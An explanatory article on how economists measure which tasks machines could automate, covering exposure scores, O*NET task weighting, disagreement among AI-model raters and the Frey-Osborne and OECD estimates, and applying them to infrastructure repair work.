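# Which tasks can be automated in the next ten to twenty years, and why repairing infrastructure resists automation

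## What does it mean for a task to be automatable?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. Economists have tried for more than a decade to measure how much work could be automated, and their estimates vary widely. A literature review by Epoch AI, a research group, cites one estimate that about half of US employment is at high risk of automation and another that puts the figure at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The estimates differ partly because "automatable" can mean that a machine has done a task in a laboratory or that firms have stopped paying people to do it.

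A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read, write and, as an agent, operate software. A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering it. Automating the repair of water mains, power lines and buildings would test both, because a repair crew has to find the fault and then fix it by hand, in a place that wasn't set up for machines.

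### From jobs to tasks

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once. Secretaries' work has changed greatly since the typewriter, but the job still exists. Economists therefore break jobs into tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Joining two pipes, for example, is a task that requires the skill of keeping a steady hand. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a new technology can affect each one differently. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online model of the US economy in 2030 by the AI company Anthropic, divides a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, those it helps with, those it automates and new ones it creates.

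Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave this approach its modern form by starting from the fact that computers follow explicit rules very fast. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following such rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. One of their examples of non-routine work was driving through city traffic, which most adults can do without being able to write out the full instructions. They also divided tasks into manual and cognitive, and made a prediction for each of the four combinations.

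| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people. Computers make the workers more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Machines replace much of the labour. | Truck driving, janitorial work. Computers have little effect either way. |

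A one-line model of production carries the reasoning:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Output *Q* depends on routine labour *L_R*, computers *C* and non-routine labour *L_N*. The equation adds routine labour and computers inside the bracket, so either can completely replace the other. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so an hour of it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. Most repair work belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where the model applies least. Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace such work nor to help it much, and they meant the equation mainly for the other three corners.

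They tested the idea by matching task descriptions from a government handbook, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work declined and non-routine cognitive work grew, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. They estimate that these shifts explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of jobs would have missed.

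The line between routine and non-routine tasks has since moved, because it depends on what machines can do at the time. Newer systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down first. *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026) ranks driving among the jobs most exposed to robots that are already available.

Autor and colleagues made a point in a footnote to their 2003 paper that has held up better. A machine can often do a manual task that seems to need adaptable eyes and hands if somebody controls the surroundings tightly enough. They credit the point to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, who observed in 1960 that "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility."

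### Four meanings of "automatable"

Simon's point is one reason why "can a machine do it?" has no single answer. Somebody who calls a task automatable may be making any of these claims:

1. Existing machines can do the task to an acceptable standard in a setting built for them, whatever the cost. Such a task is technically feasible.
2. Machines can do it in an ordinary workplace, home or street.
3. A machine does it for no more than a worker costs. The machine is then cost-competitive.
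4. Firms or workers actually use the machine. This is adoption.

Folding laundry shows how much these claims can differ. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what robots could do as of February 2026 and found that they folded laundry with reasonable reliability, so the task is technically feasible.

Housework in an ordinary home can be automated to some extent. Robots running models from the company Physical Intelligence have folded laundry in homes and with garments that were not in the models' training data. Few household tasks have been automated under those conditions. Operating appliances with unfamiliar controls is still an unsolved problem, and a home, unlike a factory, keeps changing around the robot.

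Whether the robot is cheaper than a worker depends on how much the buyer uses it. Suppose a worker paid $20 an hour folds a load in 15 minutes, so each load costs $5. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts four years and works at a fifth of the worker's speed, which is within the usual range that Rivière and Denain give. A hotel laundry that runs the robot 20 hours a day would fold 16 loads a day with it, replacing about $29,000 of labour a year for $5,000 a year in hardware. A family with four loads a week would replace only $1,040 of labour a year for the same hardware cost. These figures are invented, and they make the robot look better than it is because they leave out installation, upkeep and the person who untangles a sheet when the robot can't. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, point to items like these, namely the cost and time of fitting a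 robot into a workplace and the skill needed to program and maintain one.

The work surrounding a task can cost even more to automate. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on Anthropic's robot study, gives the example of welding. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but automating the rest of the welder's work as well, which includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as the worker. Anthropic finds that across the US economy, robots can do tasks that make up 34% of working hours, mostly in limited settings, and are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks.

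Rivière and Denain counted laundry folding among the household tasks closest to real-world deployment, which means it had not yet been deployed.

The four claims need not become true of a task in order. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks items out of storage pods in working warehouses at close to human speed, and Rivière and Denain class this kind of picking as commercially proven. But Vulcan works in an area that people stay out of and signals for help when it can't pick an item, so it has been adopted without having to cope with an ordinary workplace. A machine can also be capable of a task but not be used for it. Anthropic compared the tasks LLMs could in theory do with the tasks people used its own model, Claude, for. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory do 94% of tasks, while the observed use of Claude covered 33%. The comparison leaves out every rival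 model, so the true gap is smaller, but it is unlikely to vanish because regulation and customers' preferences can limit a machine's use even where its price is competitive.

A machine can automate a task without working the way a person does, as long as the result is acceptable, and customers sometimes settle for a different one. Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation.

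The word "do" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI distinguishes full automation of a task from partial automation, where the worker stays and gets more done, and from deskilling, where a less skilled person can perform the task. A camera that finds cracks in sewer pipes could lead to any of these, depending on who, if anyone, then looks at the pictures. Much of the research doesn't separate the three, and it tends to cover automation "in principle", leaving out cost and incentives. Most forecasts rely on exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up, and a high score does not predict that the jobs will disappear.

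### O*NET and the "share of work"

To turn judgements about tasks into a figure for a whole economy, researchers need a list of tasks. Nearly all of them use O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which succeeded the handbook that Autor and colleagues used. It condenses some 55,000 job titles into around 900 occupations, with about 18,000 statements of what people in those occupations do (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*). The current edition of O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations and scores tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. The ratings come largely from surveys in which workers say whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale that ends at "hourly or more".

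The next step is to weight the tasks. To see why, suppose a water company has 80 repairers and 20 dispatchers, all working 40 hours a week. Between them they have three tasks, and machines could do the driving and the scheduling but not the repairs.

| Task | Workers | Hours each per week | Total hours | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the site | 80 repairers | 10 | 800 | Yes |
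| Repair the pipe | 80 repairers | 30 | 2,400 | No |
| Schedule the jobs | 20 dispatchers | 40 | 800 | Yes |

Count the tasks equally and machines can do two out of three, or 67% of the work. Count hours and they can do 1,600 out of 4,000, or 40%. Both kinds of weight matter to the result. Working time alone gives 25% for the repairers and 100% for the dispatchers, and the plain average of the two occupations is 62.5%; only when the repairers count four times as heavily, because there are four times as many of them, does the figure come down to 40%. In general form:

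$$\text{share of work} = \frac{\sum_i E_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}\, a_{ik}}{\sum_i E_i}$$

*E_i* is the number of workers in occupation *i*, *π_ik* is the fraction of their time they spend on task *k*, and *a_ik* is the task's score, here 1 if a machine can do it and 0 otherwise.

Real occupations are similarly lopsided. Bouquet and Sheffi find that the median occupation has 19 tasks and that the three largest take up, on average, about 31% of the work, compared with 16% if workers split their time evenly. Tasks can also be weighted by pay instead of hours. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, the tasks that LLM-based software could speed up account for 42% of employment but 52% of wages, because better-paid people do more of them.

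O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks within an occupation last equally long. At the water company, a repairer who drives to four sites a day and carries out four repairs does each task equally often, so driving would count as half the job, although it takes only two hours out of eight. The automatable share would rise from 40% to 60% without any change in the machines. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by letting non-routine tasks last longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks lasted twice as long, the original shares still accounted for 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares, but this fell to 56% when they lasted five times as long. That is tolerable for a picture of the whole economy but less reassuring for repair work, where a single visit can take all day. Bouquet and Sheffi themselves warn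 that their method may undercount tasks that are rare and long.

The task statements also vary in how much work they cover. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" is listed as one task, but it includes reading an error code, which software does easily, and freeing a seized valve behind a boiler, which is a different kind of problem. A single score for both will be wrong about one of them.

### What infrastructure maintenance covers

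Infrastructure maintenance means inspecting, servicing and repairing pipes, power lines, electrical equipment and buildings already in use. It includes clearing a blocked sewer, testing a transformer, patching a leaking roof and replacing a pump in a flooded chamber. It does not include manufacturing the new pump, or laying pipes for a new housing estate, even if the crew that lays them also does repairs with the same excavator.

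Builders of a new structure work from a current drawing, use new parts of known size, and largely choose the order of the work. Even this is hard for robots. Rivière and Denain describe construction sites as unstructured and constantly changing, and the robots there mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. A maintenance crew faces the same difficulties and others. It has to work with whatever earlier crews left behind, the drawing may be decades old or wrong, the bolts have rusted, and residents want their water back by evening.

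In a factory, an industrial arm can weld the same joint on thousands of car frames because the line delivers every frame to the same spot. The factory's owner has paid for Simon's environmental control and spreads the cost over every car. A water company cannot rebuild a street to suit a robot just to fix one burst pipe, and the next burst will be in a different street.

In maintenance, machines have advanced furthest at inspection. Rivière and Denain report that robots already inspect infrastructure in remote places with high reliability. Repair is much less advanced. Anthropic groups general repair jobs with nursing, as work of which present-day robots can do little even in highly controlled environments. For most of what a general repairer does, then, the first obstacle is technical feasibility, even before considering cost or the conditions on a street.

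## How do researchers score how exposed an occupation is?

Any estimate of how much work machines could do depends on thousands of judgements about individual tasks. O*NET lists the tasks but doesn't include these judgements, so economists have had to supply them, in the form of exposure scores. Researchers have produced these scores by comparing AI with human abilities, rating tasks against written rules, searching patents, counting what people use AI for, and matching AI's current abilities against job requirements. The methods often give different answers, partly because they cover different machines. A score that leaves out robots is of little use for judging whether a machine could repair a power line.

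### Five ways to build a score

The economists Felten, Raj and Seamans started from abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, from written comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. For their AI Occupational Exposure index, published in 2021, they took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and had online workers judge how closely each one related to each ability. The sum of those judgements is the ability's exposure, *A_j*. An occupation's score is an average over abilities, with more weight on the ones it needs most:

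$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j\, L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}$$

*L_jk* is the level of ability *j* that occupation *k* requires, and *I_jk* is how important that ability is to the occupation. Accountants score high because they rely on reading and number skills, which are closely related to what AI does, while roofers rely on strength and balance and score low. Researchers have since applied the index outside the US. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, adapted it to 108 countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD paper covering 23 countries, found no clear relationship overall between exposure and employment growth, but among occupations that use computers heavily, the more exposed ones grew faster.

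Patents show what inventors are trying to automate, and the economist Michael Webb used them to score tasks in a 2020 paper. His method extracts verb-noun pairs from patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looks for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores high if its pairs are common in the patents. To score occupations, Webb gave more weight to tasks that workers do often or consider important, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of seven exposure measures. He scored exposure to AI, software and robots separately, so a power-line installer has three scores. A patent is weak evidence that a machine works, since an inventor can patent one that nobody ever builds.

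The most widely used scores are those that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. They considered whether access to an LLM would cut the time a worker needs for a task by at least half, without making the result worse. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM would save less than half the time, or would lower the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM in an ordinary chat window would save at least half the time.
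- E2, exposure through software: the LLM alone would not save that much, but software that somebody could build on top of it would, for instance by searching a company's records.

Raters had a separate label for tasks that depend on images, which the researchers merged with E2. The standard score for an occupation is

$$\beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2$$

where *E1* and *E2* are the shares of its tasks with each label. Tasks that need extra software count half because somebody has to invest in the software first. Eloundou and colleagues also give a lower bound, α, which counts only E1, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E2 in full. In these averages, a task that O*NET classes as "core" to the occupation weighs twice as much as a "supplemental" one.

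The researchers and a group of annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models produced one set of ratings, and GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, produced the other. The average occupation's β was 0.30 by the human ratings and 0.34 by GPT-4's. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. A worker in an occupation with a β of 0.5 may still have to do every part of the job, only faster, so the score doesn't mean that an LLM could do half of it. Eloundou and colleagues also admit that ignoring how important each task is led to some "curious results", such as a fairly high score for barbers.

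In 2026 Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which adds a count of what people do with Claude. To score above zero, a task must appear at least 100 times in Anthropic's sample of work-related use, and it must have a β of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the rule, which amounts to

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[n_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times (0.5 + 0.5\, s_i)$$

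Here *n_i* is the number of uses and *s_i* is the share of them in which Claude carried out the task instead of helping a person with it. Each bracket with a 1 in front equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. A task scores 0.7 if it meets both conditions and Claude carries it out by itself in 40% of uses. Anthropic then averages the scores of an occupation's tasks, weighting each by Claude's estimate of the time workers spend on it. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics.

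*The OECD AI exposure measure*, also from 2026, covers physical work as well. It compares what each occupation requires with what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. The comparison builds on earlier work in which the OECD and more than 50 outside experts defined five levels of AI capability in each domain, up to full human equivalence, and rated the AI of the time at level 2 or 3. If a job needs level 4 at handling objects and machines have reached level 2, they are two levels short in that domain, however good they are at the job's paperwork. The measure combines these shortfalls into an "AI Capability Gap", and a smaller gap means higher exposure. The gap is smallest for administrative and other routine information work, and largest for jobs that require responsibility, complex decisions and judgement about the particular situation.

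### Scoring a power-line installer

O*NET lists 23 tasks for *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, 22 of them core. The table shows shortened versions of five of these tasks, with the labels a strict rater and a generous rater might give them under the Eloundou rubric.

| Task | Weight | Strict rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive tools and materials to the site | 2 (core) | E0 | E0 |
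| Climb a pole or use a truck-mounted bucket to reach equipment | 2 (core) | E0 | E0 |
| Identify defective fuses, transformers or wiring, using diagrams and test instruments | 2 (core) | E0 | E2 |
| Coordinate the preparation and completion of work with other workers | 2 (core) | E0 | E2 |
| Clean, tin and splice conductors | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | E0 |

The strict rater's β is zero. Finding a defective fuse gets an E0 because somebody has to hold the instrument against the equipment, and coordinating a crew gets one because it happens largely face to face, which the rubric treats as a reason for no exposure. The generous rater reckons that software could compare the test readings with the wiring diagram, and that it could draft the crew's schedule. That gives

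$$\beta = \frac{2(0) + 2(0) + 2(0.5) + 2(0.5) + 1(0)}{9} \approx 0.22$$

The five tasks make the occupation look more exposed than it is, since most of the other 18 are things like digging holes, stringing cable and trimming trees. If all 18 are E0, the generous rater's score for the whole occupation falls to 2/45, or about 0.04. The ratings in Eloundou and colleagues' study were stricter. Power-line installers are among 34 occupations for which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 labelled any task as exposed, along with roofers' helpers, plumbers' helpers and the people who maintain railway track.

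These zeros follow from the instructions, which told raters to imagine a worker with an LLM, a laptop and whatever computer equipment the task mentions, but no other physical tools. The instructions included a repair task as an example, adjusting, cleaning or fixing equipment after an inspection, and labeled it E0 because the model "does not have access to any kind of physicality". The numbers in the table would therefore be the same even if a robot could replace a damaged pole on its own.

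Observed exposure has the same limitation, and more data on how people use Claude would not fix it. A task counts only if its β is at least 0.5, so splicing cable would score zero even if thousands of installers consulted Claude about it.

Eloundou and colleagues compared their LLM exposure ratings with earlier measures and found that occupations with higher scores on Webb's robot measure tended to have lower LLM exposure, other things being equal. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which separates physical work from work suited to LLM-like systems, found that an occupation's share of physical work had a correlation of 0.72 with Webb's robot score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The share of LLM-like work had a correlation of 0.78 with one of Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Each score therefore tracks its own kind of machine fairly well, and a power-line installer's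 LLM score of zero doesn't show whether robots could do the job. Indices built for robots exist, but they need evidence about what robots can physically do.

### How far the scores disagree

Even scores meant to measure exposure to AI can have little in common. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's patent scores and the index by Felten and colleagues, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares the two across 773 occupations and reports a correlation of 0.03, which is practically no relationship. The two results differ, but both correlations are too low for one score to substitute for the other.

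By contrast, Rai found a correlation of 0.86 between Felten's index, which is based on online workers' views about abilities, and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores, which are based on a model's ratings of tasks. Rai's explanation is that both scores rise with the amount of thinking a job requires (correlations of 0.85 and 0.70) and fall with the amount of manual ability it requires (−0.91 and −0.83). The separate AI applications in Felten's index also behave almost like one, because a single underlying factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. The two scores therefore largely sort jobs into desk work and manual work, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears. Webb's score is only weakly related to cognitive content, with a correlation of 0.13.

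LLMs work with text, so a good measure of exposure to them should be higher for desk jobs. That difference becomes a problem when researchers use the two scores to explain changes in wages or employment, because desk jobs differ from manual jobs in many ways unrelated to AI. In Rai's data, occupations with higher scores pay better, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. For a power-line installer, a low score on either measure adds little to O*NET's existing record that the job is manual.

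Some of the disagreement comes from decisions that no evidence can settle, such as how much to count E2 tasks, which need software that nobody has built yet. The right weight depends on what the score is for. The generous rater's five tasks score zero if E2 tasks count for nothing, 0.22 if they count half and 0.44 if they count in full. To test how much this choice matters across the economy, Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation under an updated version of the rubric, then adjusted the ratings towards the recorded use of Claude. With E2 tasks at half weight, they counted fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues had, but with E2 tasks at zero they counted more.

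Counting real use avoids some of these judgements, but the people who use an AI service don't represent the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) show that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's score with conversation data from different sources and used each version to estimate how AI had affected employment after 2022. Switching from Claude's consumer users to its business customers could turn an estimated job loss into a gain, or the reverse. When they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot and 93% for Claude.

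The correction also weakens one of the better arguments for observed exposure. Anthropic had compared its score with the US government's employment projections to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of extra exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' β showed no such relationship. Yin and Ogut's reweighting of the data removed about 45% of the association. The remainder is still some evidence for the score, although the government projections are only forecasts. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) adds that low use can mean that an industry is slow to adopt AI. This is a particular concern for repair crews, who spend most of the day away from a computer.

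### Asking AI to rate AI

Rating nearly 20,000 tasks by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use AI models instead. But the scores depend on which model they choose. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same tasks and the Eloundou rubric. The average exposure score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

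The spread is far wider for the headline figure, the share of occupations at high risk. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same research, one model put that share at 3% and another at 51%. A small shift in the ratings can push many occupations over a cut-off, so counts of "high-risk" jobs exaggerate the disagreement about individual tasks. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as much less exposed. The choice of model also changed estimates of AI's effect on employment. At county level, one set of ratings implied a statistically significant fall, while another implied a rise too small to distinguish from zero.

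Part of the problem is probably the rubric's age. It tells raters to imagine a model that can take in about 2,000 words and knows nothing of the past year, which was reasonable in early 2023 but is an odd instruction to give a 2026 model. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, suspect that the rubric suits GPT-4 in particular. They also report that the raters in this experiment mostly agreed about purely physical and purely linguistic work, and disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that mix cognitive and physical tasks. Somebody who digs trenches for cables is therefore likely to get the same low score from any model, while the score of a technician who diagnoses and repairs a failed substation will depend more on the rater.

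Agreement between models also wouldn't prove them right. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared AI raters with people who had experience of the work. The AI raters judged AI-written answers to work tasks, which differs from labelling task descriptions, but each answer had a human score for comparison. Workers had scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson tried 33 set-ups of AI models on 4,501 of these answers.

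All 33 AI raters did better than chance at telling which of two answers a worker had preferred, but they varied widely in how many answers they judged good enough. Workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the AI raters accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. A rater can put answers in the same order as a worker and still score them too high or too low. Suppose a worker gives five answers scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an AI model gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an answer needs at least a 7 to be accepted, the worker accepts three and the model accepts none.

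The AI ratings were also only moderately good at putting answers in the right order. The best set-up agreed with the worker on about 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each answer, without knowing the occupation, managed 64%. Lyu and Thompson could correct the average level by fitting the AI ratings to the workers' scores, but the ratings still explained at most 8.5% of the variation between individual scores. Each answer had only one human rating, so some of the unexplained variation will be the workers' own inconsistency.

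### What the rankings are good for

Defenders of exposure scores usually argue that they rank occupations usefully even if the percentages are unreliable, and there is decent evidence for this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three AI models to rate how feasibly AI could learn tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The models' ratings of individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and all three models ranked computer and mathematical occupations highest and construction lowest. Schaal also found correlations above 0.8 between reasoning models, and one of 0.72 between his own index and Eloundou and colleagues' scores, despite using a completely different prompt.

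Yin disagrees, at least about the Eloundou rubric, and told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The choice of rubric may explain some of the difference. It is also much easier to agree that programmers are more exposed to AI than bricklayers than to agree on whether accountants are more exposed than advertising managers. Lyu and Thompson found that the AI raters that were better at ordering individual answers were no better at matching the workers' averages for whole occupations. This is weak evidence against rankings of occupations, because those averages are based on few ratings and are very noisy.

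Exposure scores predict unemployment risk better when combined. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and others (2025), who found that individual scores predicted this risk poorly and sometimes contradicted each other. A weighted combination, which included Frey and Osborne's older estimates of automation risk, explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Even Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), calls the scores "useful indicators" of where AI is advancing fastest, provided that researchers publish a range instead of a single number.

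Measures of exposure to LLMs rank repair work fairly consistently. Schaal's index goes a little further, because he designed it to stay useful as models change. He had AI rate about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much digital data there is to learn from and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were among the least exposed kinds of work. But the AI ratings were based on one-line task descriptions, and Schaal didn't test them against machines attempting the work.

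## What share of work has been called automatable, and how have the forecasts fared?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two". Later estimates range from 9% to more than half. The studies disagree less about what machines can do than this range suggests, because they also differ in whether they count whole jobs or hours of work, and in whether they allow for costs and laws.

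### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Autor and colleagues had assumed that computers could replace only routine labour. By 2013 Google had cars that drove themselves in traffic, so Frey and Osborne kept the earlier production equation but changed which labour it treated as replaceable. They argued that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that didn't involve one of three "engineering bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered place. The other two were creative intelligence and social intelligence, which includes persuading and caring for people.

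Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing only ones they felt confident about. They read O*NET's description of each occupation's tasks and labelled the occupation 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of them, given enough data, and 0 if not. Accountants and dishwashers got a 1, while surgeons and clergy got a 0.

A statistical classifier then extended the labels to 702 occupations, using nine O*NET ratings that stand for the three bottlenecks:

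- Manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- Creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

The nine ratings place each occupation at a point *x* in a nine-dimensional space. The classifier, a type called a Gaussian process, fits a smooth function *f* to the 70 labelled points, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar values. It then converts *f* into a probability:

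$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

An *f* of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and an *f* of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets an *f* close to zero and therefore a probability close to one half. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, and those with a probability below 0.3 employed 33%.

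To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. The labels were therefore consistent with the O*NET ratings, but the test couldn't show whether they were right.

The results for people who repair infrastructure are odd.

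| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Power-line installers and repairers | 0.097 |
| Electricians | 0.15 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 0.35 |
| Powerhouse, substation and relay repairers | 0.38 |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 0.64 |
| Septic tank servicers and sewer pipe cleaners | 0.83 |
| Highway maintenance workers | 0.87 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |

All of these people work with their hands in places not set up for machines, yet their scores cover most of the scale, partly because the classifier had almost no repair work to learn from. None of the 70 labelled occupations belongs to the US government's category for installation, maintenance and repair. The only two building trades among them are plumbers, labelled 0, and sheet metal workers, labelled 1. The classifier therefore extrapolated the score for power-line repairers from quite different jobs.

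Frey and Osborne noted that most repair occupations fell in the medium-risk group, and took this to mean that machines would gradually take over such work as their dexterity improved. But the classifier also gives a middling score to occupations unlike any it was trained on.

The manipulation bottleneck also had less influence than its name suggests. High-risk occupations required more manual dexterity on average than low-risk ones (36 against 22 on O*NET's scale) and more work in cramped spaces (31 against about 20), but much less originality and social perceptiveness. The ratings therefore mostly separated professionals and managers from everybody else. No robot of the time could repair a roof, so roofers probably scored 0.90 because their job involves little persuasion or invention.

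### Why individual jobs gave 9% and 14%

Frey and Osborne gave everybody in an occupation the same score. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different things. They scored each worker separately, using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which people in many countries report what they do at work.

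The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent matched several of Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. Arntz and colleagues assigned all of them to the respondent and ran a regression that predicted the probability from the person's tasks, education, income and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to whichever probability was closest to the prediction, ran the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled. They applied the resulting equation to workers in 21 countries. Only 9% of American workers had a predicted probability of at least 70%. The average share across the countries was also 9%, and individual countries ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

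The estimate for Germany depends heavily on the method. Arntz and colleagues put 12% of German jobs at risk, while an earlier study they cite put 59% at risk by applying the American occupational scores directly to German employment.

They had not reassessed what machines could do, since their scores ultimately came from Frey and Osborne's 70 labels. Much of the fall comes from the 70% threshold. Suppose ten clerks share an occupational score of 0.74, so all ten count as high-risk. Data on their individual tasks might put four of them at 0.86 and six at 0.66. The average is still 0.74, but only four now count as high-risk. Using a regression adds to this effect, because predicted scores normally vary less than the scores behind them. Many jobs just below the threshold would still contain plenty of automatable tasks, so a figure of 9% doesn't mean that machines could do only 9% of the work.

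Arntz and colleagues had evidence that the occupational scores were too high. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the chance was 92% and the share was 4%. How far this lowers the risk depends on whether the contact is essential to the job. Frey and Osborne had pointed out that cashiers' work also involves face-to-face contact, but self-service technology had largely replaced it.

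In 2018 Nedelkoska and Quintini repeated the exercise in *Automation, skills use and training*, with finer occupational categories and a closer match to the original bottlenecks. They used the Canadian part of the survey because it recorded occupations in more detail (Quintini 2019). They put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above the 70% line, or more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Their figure for the US was 10%, according to Hyee in an OECD publication. The two studies therefore nearly agree about the US, and the gap between 9% and 14% comes from other countries.

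Neither study is much use for judging repair work. In the regression by Arntz and colleagues, jobs that involved more use of fingers and hands had higher automatability scores, which is expected given labels that favoured professional work. Survey data can account for differences between two plumbers' jobs, but they can't correct a mistaken view of how hard plumbing is for a robot.

### Counting hours instead of jobs

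The consultancy McKinsey avoided the threshold by estimating how much working time machines could take over. According to its early chart *The technical potential for automation in the US*, adapting already demonstrated technology could automate 78% of the time people spent on physical work in predictable surroundings, but only 25% in unpredictable ones. The figures were 69% for data processing and 9% for managing people.

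This split explains much of the difference between a factory and a building site. In manufacturing, predictable physical work took up 33% of working time and unpredictable physical work 8%. In construction the shares were 10% and 41%. If the national percentages held within each industry, the automatable share of physical work would be

$$\text{manufacturing: } \frac{0.33 \times 78\% + 0.08 \times 25\%}{0.33 + 0.08} \approx 68\%$$

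$$\text{construction: } \frac{0.10 \times 78\% + 0.41 \times 25\%}{0.10 + 0.41} \approx 35\%$$

The 25% is an average across industries ranging from farming to mining, so the automatable share of a crew's work repairing a burst main would be closer to the construction figure, and possibly below it.

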